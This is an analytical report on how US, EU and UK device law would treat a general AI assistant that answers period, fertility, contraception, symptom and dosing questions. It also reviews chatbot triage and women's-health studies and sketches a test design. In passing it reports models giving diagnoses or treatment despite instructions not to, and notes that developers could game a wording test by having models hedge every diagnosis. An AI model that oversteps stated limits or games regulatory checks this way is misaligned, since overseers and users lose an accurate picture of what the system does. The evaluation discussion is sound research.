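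The company also measured the share of green days, which stayed at about 48%. This second measure is a safeguard because software that marked every day red would never endanger anyone but would be useless. An assistant that answered "no" to request E whatever the date would be useless in the same way.

These results come from the maker and are not a new Pearl Index. The company excluded cycles with very few temperature readings and cycles in which the user conceived. FDA allowed this because it was assessing whether the new algorithm was at least as good as an earlier one with a known failure rate. An assistant has no such predecessor to be compared with.

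FDA also approved a plan that lets Natural Cycles add other wearables as sources of temperature data without a new submission, provided each one passes tests agreed in advance. Replacing the algorithm had required a full review. A firm that sold an authorised contraception function built on a general model would have to consider whether each new version of the model needed one too.

### Pregnancies in Sweden and an advertisement in Britain

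In January 2018, before FDA had made its decision on Natural Cycles, the Stockholm hospital Södersjukhuset reported the app to the Swedish Medical Products Agency. 9to5Mac reported that of 668 women who had sought an abortion at the hospital between September and the end of 2017, 37 had been using the app. The company replied that more users would inevitably mean more unintended pregnancies, according to Fortune (2018).

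The company had a point, because a failure rate cannot be calculated from 37 pregnancies without knowing how many women were using the app. The Swedish Medical Products Agency required monthly reports on active users, unwanted pregnancies and the Pearl Index in Sweden for the first half of 2018. The reports showed 676 pregnancies over the six months and an index between 6.6 and 6.9, which implies that roughly 20,000 women were using the app at any one time. The clinical evaluation behind the European certificate had given a typical-use rate of 6.9. The agency concluded that the app was performing as its maker had said, and closed the case after the company stated the risk of pregnancy more clearly in the app and its instructions. The agency had also asked for better tracing of software versions, according to Digital Health's *Swedish authorities complete assessment of Natural Cycles app*.

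This inquiry would be very hard to repeat for a general assistant. Doctors would have to find out that a patient had relied on a chatbot, and she may not think of it as her method of contraception. Even then, the chatbot's maker could not readily say how many other women were doing the same, and regulators would have no certified failure rate to compare with the result.

In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority upheld complaints in August 2018 about two claims in a Facebook post from July 2017, which called Natural Cycles a "highly accurate, certified, contraceptive app" and a clinically tested alternative to birth control. The authority took expert advice on the company's studies, the most important of which had over 22,000 users, and found that women had used the app exactly as instructed in only 9.6% of cycles. An accuracy claim therefore had to reflect typical use, in which the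 app was about as effective as condoms and much less effective than implants or intrauterine devices. The authority accepted that the app could work as birth control and that "clinically tested" was unlikely to mislead by itself.

The Natural Cycles ruling would be a problem for an AI firm that advertised its assistant's score on well-written fertility questions, because real users leave out recent pill use or forget a period, much as Natural Cycles users skipped temperature readings.

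### Trackers that disclaim contraception

Most period trackers have never had to meet these requirements, because their makers don't sell them as contraception. One example is Clue, whose Clue Conceive mode uses period dates to predict the best days for trying to conceive.

FDA has a separate product code, LHD, for devices that help people conceive. FDA's *TPLC* database lists them as unclassified, and Innolitics' *Device, Fertility Diagnostic, Proceptive*, a copy of the agency's entry for the code, marks them "Enforcement Discretion". FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* explains that under this policy the agency doesn't expect makers to apply for review or register their software. Clue registered anyway, and the AccessGUDID entry for its ordinary app shows code LHD but no premarket submission number. Firms can still seek review, and FDA's database shows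 one clearance under the code, for the Swiss company Ava.

Natural Cycles' conception mode also falls under LHD, and FDA left it out of the De Novo review in 2018. FDA therefore treated the same app and data very differently depending on whether the user wanted to conceive. This makes enforcement discretion more likely for request D than FDA's lists of software examples alone suggest.

Companies that make period trackers have reason to say their apps are not for contraception, since the apps in *Period tracker applications* rarely predicted the right day of ovulation. Natural Cycles' much higher figure of 88.85% overstates its advantage, because a calendar app has to predict ovulation in advance, while Natural Cycles could use temperatures from the same cycle, including those taken after ovulation.

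#### Does the system reward the disclaimer?

Critics can object that FDA's approach gives companies a reason to deny how customers use their products. Clue's two products show how this could happen. Clue says that Clue Conceive works best for cycles of 20 to 40 days that vary by no more than nine days, the same limits that applied to Clue Birth Control, but it lets anyone use Clue Conceive, however irregular her cycles. Clue Birth Control, which needed a clinical trial and a screening process, seems to have disappeared, while Clue Conceive needed neither and is on sale. A woman who wants to avoid pregnancy can still open Clue Conceive and abstain on the days it highlights.

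Clue's help pages do warn that the mode lacks "the necessary safety precautions" for birth control and that using it that way may raise the risk of an unintended pregnancy. But Clue also explains the lack of FDA review by saying that products like Clue Conceive "carry no risk of harm to people", which is consistent with the warning only if users follow it.

FDA's position is still defensible. A conception app is meant to highlight the best few days, and holding it to contraceptive standards would make it worse at that or drive it off the market. A specific warning probably does some good, though how much depends on how many users ignore it. The objection is strongest when a company knows from its own data that many customers are avoiding pregnancy with a product it sells for something else, because the company then gains from a use it has not tested.

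An assistant's maker would have trouble relying on the same precedent. Clue's warning refers to contraception, while the health modes' disclaimers refer to diagnosis and treatment. Clue Conceive also works as its warning describes. It shows fertile days and leaves any conclusion about safe days to the user, whereas an assistant that replies "yes, tonight is safe" draws that conclusion for her.

### Request E and the special controls

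FDA had apparently authorised no generative AI device by June 2026, so no general assistant had satisfied it on any of these points. Firms may have privately tested their assistants on contraception questions. Some points would be much easier for them to satisfy than others.

| What a contraception app had to show | Position of a general assistant answering request E |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness in its intended users | No failure rate that FDA has reviewed, and no defined group of users in whom to measure one |
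| Users can tell whether it suits them | No compulsory screening in plain chat; the model may or may not ask about recent pregnancy or hormones |
| A documented fertility algorithm | The method can change with the wording of the request or the version of the model |
| Alerts for entries outside the expected range | Possible, but dependent on the model noticing the problem |
| A process for security flaws | Probably within reach for a large AI firm |
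| Warnings and directions for contraception | The model can include them in a reply, but general disclaimers don't supply them |
| A study summary and comparison with other methods | The model can quote published rates for other methods, but has no reviewed rate of its own to set beside them |

Effectiveness is the hardest requirement to meet. To calculate a Pearl Index, a firm would have to recruit women who rely on the assistant for contraception, count the months they do so and find out who becomes pregnant. It could run such a trial with a fixed model and fixed instructions, but the result would apply only to that setup. The firm would learn little about how well the assistant works for a woman who asks the same question in the middle of an ordinary chat, with half her dates missing.

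A contraception app's maker has to document for FDA how its software responds to entries outside the expected range, including any alerts. If the example user forgot to log one period, the log would show a 61-day cycle. A general assistant might question that cycle in one conversation and average it in with the others in the next.

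## Applying the European Union and United Kingdom rules

If the example user lived in Lyon, the EU's Medical Device Regulation would apply to her six requests. In Leeds, Great Britain's rules would apply, which are still based on the older EU directives that the Regulation replaced. Northern Ireland follows the Regulation. Like the American system, the EU and British systems depend on what the manufacturer intends a product to do, but they rely more on the manufacturer's own words. Both also mention conception in their definitions of a device.

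The health modes launched in the United States, so women in the European Union or the United Kingdom who keep a symptom or fertility diary in an assistant probably do so in ordinary chats. The case for calling the assistant a medical device is weaker when it is used that way.

### Intended purpose in EU law

Article 2(12) of the Regulation defines intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states for a device in its label, instructions, promotional or sales material and clinical evaluation. Unlike the US rule, it doesn't mention design, circumstances of sale or known use. If OpenAI's usage data showed that thousands of women asked ChatGPT about safe days, a European regulator would struggle to use the data as evidence of intended purpose unless OpenAI had also said something to encourage the practice.

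A disclaimer matters more under this definition because it is one of the manufacturer's statements. But advertisements also count, so a firm that promoted its assistant for finding safe days could hardly rely on a disclaimer in its terms of use.

Recital 19, in the Regulation's explanatory preamble, excludes "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting", as well as software for lifestyle and well-being. This is the most favorable text in EU law for the maker of a general assistant. But the recital distinguishes such software from software that a manufacturer specifically intends for a medical purpose, and one product can contain both. For example, a spreadsheet that a company sells for calculating insulin doses is not general software, even though the program it runs in is.

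The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this boundary in two cases under the older directives. *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012) concerned a system for recording electrical activity in the brain that its maker said was not for medical use. The court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, many sports products that measure the body would need medical certification. Ovulation is a physiological process, so this ruling would help a firm whose assistant only charts a user's temperature.

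*Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017) concerned Philips software that helped hospital doctors prescribe medicines in intensive care and anaesthesia. France required a national certificate for prescribing software, and Philips and the trade association Snitem objected that EU device law already covered the product. The court held that a function is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though software doesn't act directly on the body. Software is not a device if it only stores and transmits data or only repeats the contraindications in a drug's official instructions. If a product combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones are devices.

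*Snitem* distinguishes between an assistant that shows the example user the dose in a medicine's leaflet and one that calculates a new dose from her records. It is weaker support for finding that a general assistant has a medical purpose at all, because Philips clearly intended its software for hospital prescribing. The court's solution also depends on the manufacturer being able to identify the medical module, which is hard when one language model produces every answer.

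### The conception clause

Article 2(1) lists the medical purposes that make a product a device, most of which concern disease, injury or disability. It also covers devices "for the control or support of conception", so a regulator doesn't have to argue that pregnancy is a condition or that showing someone a date affects a function of the body.

"Control" covers contraception, and "support" most naturally means help with conceiving. Software that a firm intends for request D is therefore a device in the EU, as is software for request E. The clause also makes *Brain Products* much less useful to a firm that offers to find fertile days, because supporting conception is enough to make the software a device.

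The firm must still intend that use. A plain chatbot that estimates fertile days when a user asks is probably outside the clause, because its maker has not offered it for conception. If the maker added "When am I most fertile?" to its suggested prompts, a regulator could reasonably treat that prompt as a promotional statement.

### How Rules 11 and 15 set the class

Once a function qualifies as a device, Annex VIII of the Regulation determines its class. A manufacturer can generally declare for itself that Class I software meets the requirements. For Classes IIa, IIb and III, a notified body must assess the product first.

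Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa by default. The software moves up to Class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for monitoring physiological processes is also in Class IIa, or IIb if changes in a vital measurement could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

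A notified body might put a symptom checker that answers request C in Class III. Pelvic pain has many minor causes, but it can also come from an ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb, and wrongly reassuring a woman who has one could contribute to her death. The class for request F depends on the medicine, because a wrong dose of insulin is far more dangerous than a wrong dose of most skin creams. A general assistant will discuss both, so a firm that wanted a lower class would have to restrict the medicines its assistant covers.

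Rule 15 puts devices for contraception in Class IIb, or in Class III if they are implants or stay in the body for a long time. If two rules apply to the same device, the stricter one determines its class, so a firm couldn't use Rule 11 to put a contraception function in a lower class.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member state representatives, explains in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) how the rules apply to software. The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers usually start with it. To qualify as medical device software, a program must do more with data than store, communicate or simply search it, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that MDCG reserves the monitoring part of Rule 11 for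 software intended "only" for monitoring, because most software that monitors the body also informs medical decisions.

One of MDCG's original examples is very close to request D. It is an app for supporting conception that uses temperatures and period dates to show whether the user is fertile that day, with a red light for fertile and a green one for infertile. MDCG put this app in Class I. Natural Cycles' product has nearly the same display but is in Class IIb. The two differ mainly in what their manufacturers say they are for, and that determines whether a notified body examines the product. So the EU gives firms much the same incentive to disclaim contraception as FDA does, although the maker of a Class I app must still keep technical documentation, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor the product after launch.

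MDCG revised the guidance in June 2025. Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) found no substantive changes but noted that the scope now expressly includes AI. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) reports that the revision also explains how Rule 11 applies to software for preventing disease and stresses that manufacturers must word the intended purpose precisely. The purpose of a general assistant is hard to word precisely.

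Companion guidance from the same month clarifies the responsibilities of platforms that distribute medical apps, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025). The guidance could matter to a company that lets other developers publish fertility trackers inside its assistant.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. None of these duties requires a company to show that its model can identify a fertile day. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to document their models, give information to firms that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European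 Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

High-risk AI systems must meet stricter requirements under the Act, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. A contraception function in Class IIb would therefore be high-risk, but a conception function in Class I would not. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not everyday questions about symptoms or fertility. An assistant with no intended medical purpose is therefore not subject to the stricter requirements of either law.

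The Act originally applied the high-risk requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, supported a delay. Firms should probably plan for the 2028 date, but they should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

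A small company that turned a general model into a contraception product would have the duties of a high-risk system's provider, even though it had not trained the model. It would need some information from the model's maker, which is one reason makers of general-purpose models have documentation duties.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a wider reform of device law. It would rewrite Rule 11 so that more software could stay in the lower classes, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Parliament and the Council must agree to the reform, and the existing Rule 11 continues to apply until they adopt a replacement. If they do, a function for request C might face less scrutiny than it would today.

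### Great Britain's older definition

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material again determine a product's intended purpose. The definition of a device in Great Britain includes the "control of conception" but doesn't mention supporting conception.

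The UK rules clearly cover software for contraception, but the status of software for request D is less certain than in the EU. A firm could argue that "control" means prevention. The MHRA could reply that choosing when to conceive is also a form of control, or that the software investigates a physiological process for a medical purpose. The second reply would be stronger if the user is having trouble conceiving than if she has just started trying.

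Great Britain's risk classes also differ from the EU's. Both put contraceptives in Class IIb, but Great Britain has no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11. In Great Britain, diagnostic software generally reaches Class IIa only if it allows "direct diagnosis", and much other medical software remains in Class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The meaning of "direct diagnosis" therefore often determines whether anyone outside the company checks a product before launch.

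### The AI Airlock workshop

MHRA works with companies through its AI Airlock programme to find out how existing rules apply to new AI products. On 5 February 2026, it brought together regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives to discuss language models and intended purpose. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published in June, summarises the delegates' views and states that it is not MHRA policy.

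One of the two products the delegates discussed was Nu, an AI health coach from the digital healthcare provider Numan. Numan positions Nu as a wellness tool but planned to have it explain users' blood test results. The delegates thought the use of personal medical data would be a key factor in whether Nu became a medical device. They thought it might come close to being one if it interpreted someone's results to diagnose, manage or treat a condition, or if Numan claimed it did.

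MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), a later synthesis of the programme's findings, adds that a combination of features changed the participants' impression of Nu, rather than any single one: blood results that clinicians had reviewed, memory over time and personalisation for a condition, all within a clinical service. MHRA concluded that firms should periodically review how their features interact as well as checking each new one.

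The same approach would help in judging a general assistant. Memory, file uploads and reminders are useful for any task, but together they can make the assistant work much like a fertility tracker. However, the user of a general chatbot combines these features herself, which is weaker evidence of the maker's intent than Numan's decision to put Nu inside a clinical service.

The delegates also looked for language that suggests a medical purpose, such as instructions to change a dose. They listed verbs including "diagnose" and "prescribe", but also "analyse", "assess" and "estimate". They recognised that no single word was decisive. For example, advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it might be medical advice for a patient taking medicine for obesity.

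#### "You may have" and "you have"

The delegates didn't regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user. They thought a product that told users "You have this disease" was giving medical advice and was likely to be a device. In that case, they felt that a simple disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" wouldn't be enough, and that the product's actual function and risks should decide its status.

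This distinction is hard to reconcile with how the same document describes direct diagnosis. MHRA states that, for products meant for lay users, an "indicative diagnosis" may be enough to imply direct diagnosis. "You may have endometriosis" is an indicative diagnosis in any ordinary sense. The delegates were discussing whether a product is a device, while direct diagnosis concerns its class. Still, it would be odd if the same sentence could keep one product out of the rules and put another in a higher class.

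#### Disclaimers and unregulated models

The other product at the workshop, TORTUS, provides some experimental support for the delegates' view of disclaimers. It uses a language model to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. When the company tested it in real use, about 39% of notes contained output outside its intended purpose without active guardrails, and 20% did with them. MHRA described disclaimers as passive controls that do not stop a model from producing such content. TORTUS is a tool for clinicians, so these percentages can't be applied to fertility questions, but they show how often a model can exceed its stated purpose without anyone asking it to.

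The delegates recognised that strong guardrails can put a regulated product at a disadvantage. If a regulated health coach refuses to answer a question about pain, its user can ask a general assistant that will. They therefore strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. The merits of this proposal depend partly on what people would do without that advice.

They also suggested that the makers of products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why a product is not a medical device and how the company stops it from gradually acquiring medical functions. MHRA would not enforce these statements, because the products would be outside its remit. A statement for a general assistant could still be revealing, because its maker would have to explain publicly why answering request E did not amount to control of conception, or describe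 the safeguards that prevent such answers.

### Does hedged wording change what a user does?

The "may have" distinction assumes that a hedge leaves the decision to the user. Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues tested a related idea in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. The phrases reduced but did not eliminate their reliance on the AI's wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

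So wording can affect decisions, but the results give only limited support to the delegates' distinction. "You may have this disease" is closer to the impersonal hedge than the personal one, since it expresses uncertainty about the user's body without saying that the AI might be wrong. The participants were also answering set questions rather than coping with pain or deciding whether to have sex that night.

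A hedge is probably most useful for request C. If the assistant tells the example user that she may have endometriosis, she can ask a doctor to investigate. Even a confident "You have endometriosis" might lead her to make the same appointment. False reassurance is more dangerous, and "It may just be period pain" could delay treatment even though it is hedged.

For request E, the delegates' test can favour the worse answer. Suppose the user asks on day 18 of her 33-day cycle, when her chance of conceiving is about 31%. One assistant replies, "You may be past your fertile days." Another replies, "Treat tonight as fertile, because your temperature hasn't risen." The first answer is hedged and leaves the decision to her, but it gives her no idea of the risk and makes unprotected sex sound reasonable. The second is definite and much safer, but it looks more like medical advice under the test,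 so a regulator who relied on wording would encourage developers to give the first.

Developers could also easily exploit such a test by training a model to put "may" in every diagnosis. MHRA's programme report moves away from the distinction and concludes that direct diagnosis "cannot be defined by language alone". Participants gave weight to wording and disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but MHRA found that assessments were more reliable when they considered the whole product. It recommends that companies support their case with example outputs and user journeys. For a general assistant, that would mean showing how the conversation continues after "you may have", including when the user asks which cause is most likely.

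### Later UK recommendations

MHRA's programme report recommends new guidance on AI software, based on how decisive and clinically specific the software's output is, who uses it and how likely it is to influence a diagnosis. The recommendations are for MHRA to consider and do not change the law. MHRA has since issued guidance on using language models to transcribe and summarise consultations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that tools intended solely for transcription, summaries, draft letters or suggested codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. This guidance is little help to the maker of a consumer assistant, because no clinician reviews what the example user reads.

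A broader change may come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that MHRA set up in September 2025. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one proposal, staged authorisation, to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. The commission also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement, including fines.

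Staged authorisation would suit a company that wants to sell a medical chatbot, but it would not affect a general assistant whose maker denies any medical purpose. The commission's call for a clearer definition of a medical device matters more for such an assistant. According to HTN, the commission also wants a classification system that addresses the weaknesses of self-declared Class I. Such a system could lead to outside checks on conception software.

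MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. A new definition could still include or exclude general assistants. The trade association techUK had asked MHRA to clarify the rules so that they would be less likely to cover general AI unintentionally, while the workshop delegates wanted general models to stop giving medical advice.

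### Requests A to F in three jurisdictions

The table assumes, as the US sorting did, that the firm intends each function.

| Request | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Store these dates | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| B. Show me the trend | Not a device if it only displays entries; Class IIa if meant for medical monitoring | Not a device if it only displays entries; otherwise probably Class I | Enforcement discretion for temperature |
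| C. What could be causing this pain? | Not a device for general information; Class IIa or higher for a personal diagnosis | Same division; Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis | Enforcement discretion for a general list; regulated for a personal diagnosis |
| D. Which days are best for conceiving? | Device, probably Class I | Probably a device, Class I | Probably a device, but FDA might not enforce the rules |
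| E. Is tonight safe without contraception? | Device, Class IIb | Device, Class IIb | Regulated device, Class II |
| F. Should I change the dose of my medicine? | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, class uncertain | Regulated device |

All three jurisdictions treat A alike because storing dates has no medical purpose. The results for B differ because the EU and Great Britain have no equivalent of FDA's list for enforcement discretion. There, whether a temperature chart is a device depends on whether the firm offers it for a medical purpose. The same difference affects C, because FDA can choose not to enforce device requirements for a symptom checklist without deciding whether it is a device, while a European manufacturer has to decide whether its list is general information or a diagnostic aid.

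The largest legal difference concerns D. In the United States, a maker of conception software can rely on enforcement discretion and need not register it. In the EU, the conception clause makes the same software a device, and its maker must meet the Class I requirements even though no notified body checks the product. The result is probably the same in Great Britain, but the narrower wording there gives the maker more room to argue that its software is not a device.

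E is a regulated function everywhere. For F, the main difference is that the EU's Rule 11 raises the class as the possible harm from a wrong dose increases, while Great Britain's older rules have no such scale for software. An assistant that advised on insulin could therefore face a demanding assessment in the EU but, if it qualified only for Class I in Great Britain, no assessment there before launch.

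## Testing whether an assistant tracks and advises safely

The legal category of a function doesn't show how well an assistant performs it. Researchers have tested chatbots on medical emergencies and women's health, and with members of the public, but they often used models that have since been replaced. There seems to be no published test of whether a general assistant can identify fertile days. The existing studies are still useful for designing one, because they show how easily a test can measure the wrong thing.

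### Can instructions keep a model within limits?

A firm that wants to avoid being regulated as a device maker might tell its model not to give specific diagnoses or treatment advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this approach on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3, both now superseded. Their prompt told each model that it was a tool for a doctor's office, that FDA had not authorised it, and that it therefore must not issue specific directives, especially in time-critical cases. They asked for advice on preventive care and on an emergency in each of five specialties, and ran every scenario five times.

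Both models' final answers about prevention stayed within the limits. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's (13 of 25) went beyond them by naming a diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates.

But the advice was clinically appropriate every time. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose breaks the instruction but may save a life. The study therefore measured compliance with the instruction, not safety, and a test of request E needs to score the two separately.

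### The ChatGPT Health triage study

Request C depends on triage, or judging how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health mode from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after OpenAI announced it. According to the study's log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini, which is also out of date. The main analysis used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), and could not ask questions first.

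News coverage focused on the finding that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions. The chatbot underestimated urgency in 28 of 32 answers about worsening asthma and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about unmistakable emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis. Combining the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the testers count. The chatbot also overestimated urgency, recommending a doctor's appointment in 64.8% of answers about people who could have stayed at home.

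None of these percentages applies to the example user's pelvic pain, because the 39 scenarios include appendicitis but not period pain, endometriosis or ectopic pregnancy.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined that kind of objection by giving the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases behind the headline figure, the rate of underestimated urgency changed with the format:

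| How the testers asked | How the model answered | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 21% |

OpenAI was right that the format matters, but more natural conversation did not improve the score. The free-text answers scored worst partly because of how the graders had to mark them. Every "miss" was advice to see a doctor soon, typically the same day, which the graders recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that a proper test must supply scripted answers to the model's questions before scoring its final advice.

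Conditional advice is useful only if the reader can find the instruction in it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another triage benchmark, shows a ChatGPT-5.5 reply about dizziness that combined self-care, conditions for seeking urgent care and a request for more information, so a lay person couldn't easily tell what to do immediately. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 answers that underestimated an emergency.

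### What happens when people use the chatbot themselves

All of these cases came from testers who knew which facts mattered. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 UK adults received medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to name possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now superseded, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

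On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The chatbot users were also no better than the control group at choosing what action to take. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users also often failed to pick out the right condition when the model mentioned it. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and received opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

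The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users performed better than people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A firm therefore has to recruit people to finish testing request C. Newer models may ask better questions, but showing that they close the gap would take another trial with real users.

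#### Evidence of benefit

Preparing for an appointment is a more promising use. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical visit. The chatbot gathered their history, explained what to expect and helped them list questions. In surveys after 460 conversations, 73.8% of its users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, up from 67.1% in the control group.

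The control group also had a chatbot, which used the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) with minimal instructions. The study therefore shows the value of a structured conversation, but not whether a chatbot is better than a notebook or a search engine. All the researchers worked for Google, and they excluded pregnant people and anyone with a sexually transmitted infection. Even so, the result is encouraging for the example user, whose diary could become a one-page summary of when her pain occurs and what she wants to ask a gynaecologist.

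It is harder to show that chatbots lead people to seek care earlier. Tan and colleagues' participants were already preparing for a visit. In the Oxford-led trial, GPT-4o users tended to rate their scenarios as slightly more urgent than the control group did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cautious advice could bring some people to a doctor sooner, but it could also lead others to make needless appointments.

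A fair comparison also depends on the request. For C, the realistic alternative may be a web search or weeks of waiting, so an imperfect assistant could still help. For D, the alternative is a period app, and the commercial apps discussed earlier rarely predicted the right day of ovulation. For E, the alternatives include condoms and an authorised app with a measured failure rate, so the assistant has to meet a much higher standard.

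### Tests on periods, fertility and contraception

Two benchmarks cover women's health directly. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) put 47 questions to 22 models three times each and used another language model to score their responses against answers written by doctors and nurses. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 72.1%. Contraception was the hardest topic, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 54.8% and GPT-5.4 57.9%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

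The safety results varied more than the averages did. Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe advice or left out something important for safety in 12.8% of answers, and GPT-5.4 did so in 47.5%. These rates are probably harsher than a doctor's judgement would be, because the scoring model had to fail an answer on any point it didn't clearly meet. The scorer was also a Claude model, but it didn't know which model had written each answer, and GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, ranked the models in nearly the same order. However, the two judges agreed on whether an answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect only 51.6% of the time, so single verdicts are unreliable.

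*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 96 questions chosen because a model had already answered them wrongly. The models failed about 60% of these questions. Experts had judged 27.8% of the answers to the original 345 questions incorrect, which is closer to an ordinary error rate for models of that period.

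The five contraception questions in *WHBench* cover breastfeeding after childbirth, repeated emergency contraception, contraception after a missed abortion, an epilepsy drug that interacts with hormones, and options after breast cancer, but none is about fertile days. In *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical search tool ten invented cases, but these were about hormonal methods. *Performance of large language models as an information resource* covered periods that stop because the brain's hormone signals are disrupted. ChatGPT 4.0, an old version, answered 9 of 11 patient questions accurately.

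These studies mostly used questions that a textbook or guideline can answer. The example user's questions depend on her log, so a model that knows every contraception guideline could still answer them wrongly by using the wrong start date. None of the studies tested whether a model can recall a date from six weeks earlier, replace an entry that the user has corrected, count the day of her cycle, notice a missing period, or refuse to turn a conception estimate into a list of safe days.

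### A test for requests A to F

The tester needs logs in which the right answer is known. For invented logs, she can choose the day of ovulation first and then write period dates and temperatures to match. For example, the example user's five cycles could begin on 3 January, 30 January, 2 March, 30 March and 2 May 2026, with the next period starting on 31 May. These dates give the familiar cycle lengths of 27, 31, 28, 33 and 29 days. She sets the next ovulation for 18 June and sends request E on 17 June, which is day 18 of the cycle and one of the most fertile days. The temperatures have not yet risen by then.

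Small changes to this log can show what the assistant gets wrong:

- Removing 30 March leaves a false cycle of 61 days, which the assistant should question.
- Moving every date to 2028 makes the second cycle 32 days long, because 2028 is a leap year.
- Writing 2 March as "02/03" makes the date ambiguous between British and American users.
- Adding that she stopped taking the pill in April makes the earlier cycles a poor guide.

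Other logs should record very irregular cycles, no ovulation or a recent birth. Invented temperatures tend to be tidier than real ones, so the set should also include real logs, shared with consent, from women whose hormone tests dated their ovulation.

The tester should then supply each log in three ways: all at once, spread over weeks of unrelated conversation, and through saved memory in a new chat. If the assistant answers correctly when given all the dates at once but incorrectly after a long conversation, the problem is recall, not arithmetic.

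| Request | What to include | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A. Store these dates | A date that the user later corrects | A lost or invented date, or continued use of the old one |
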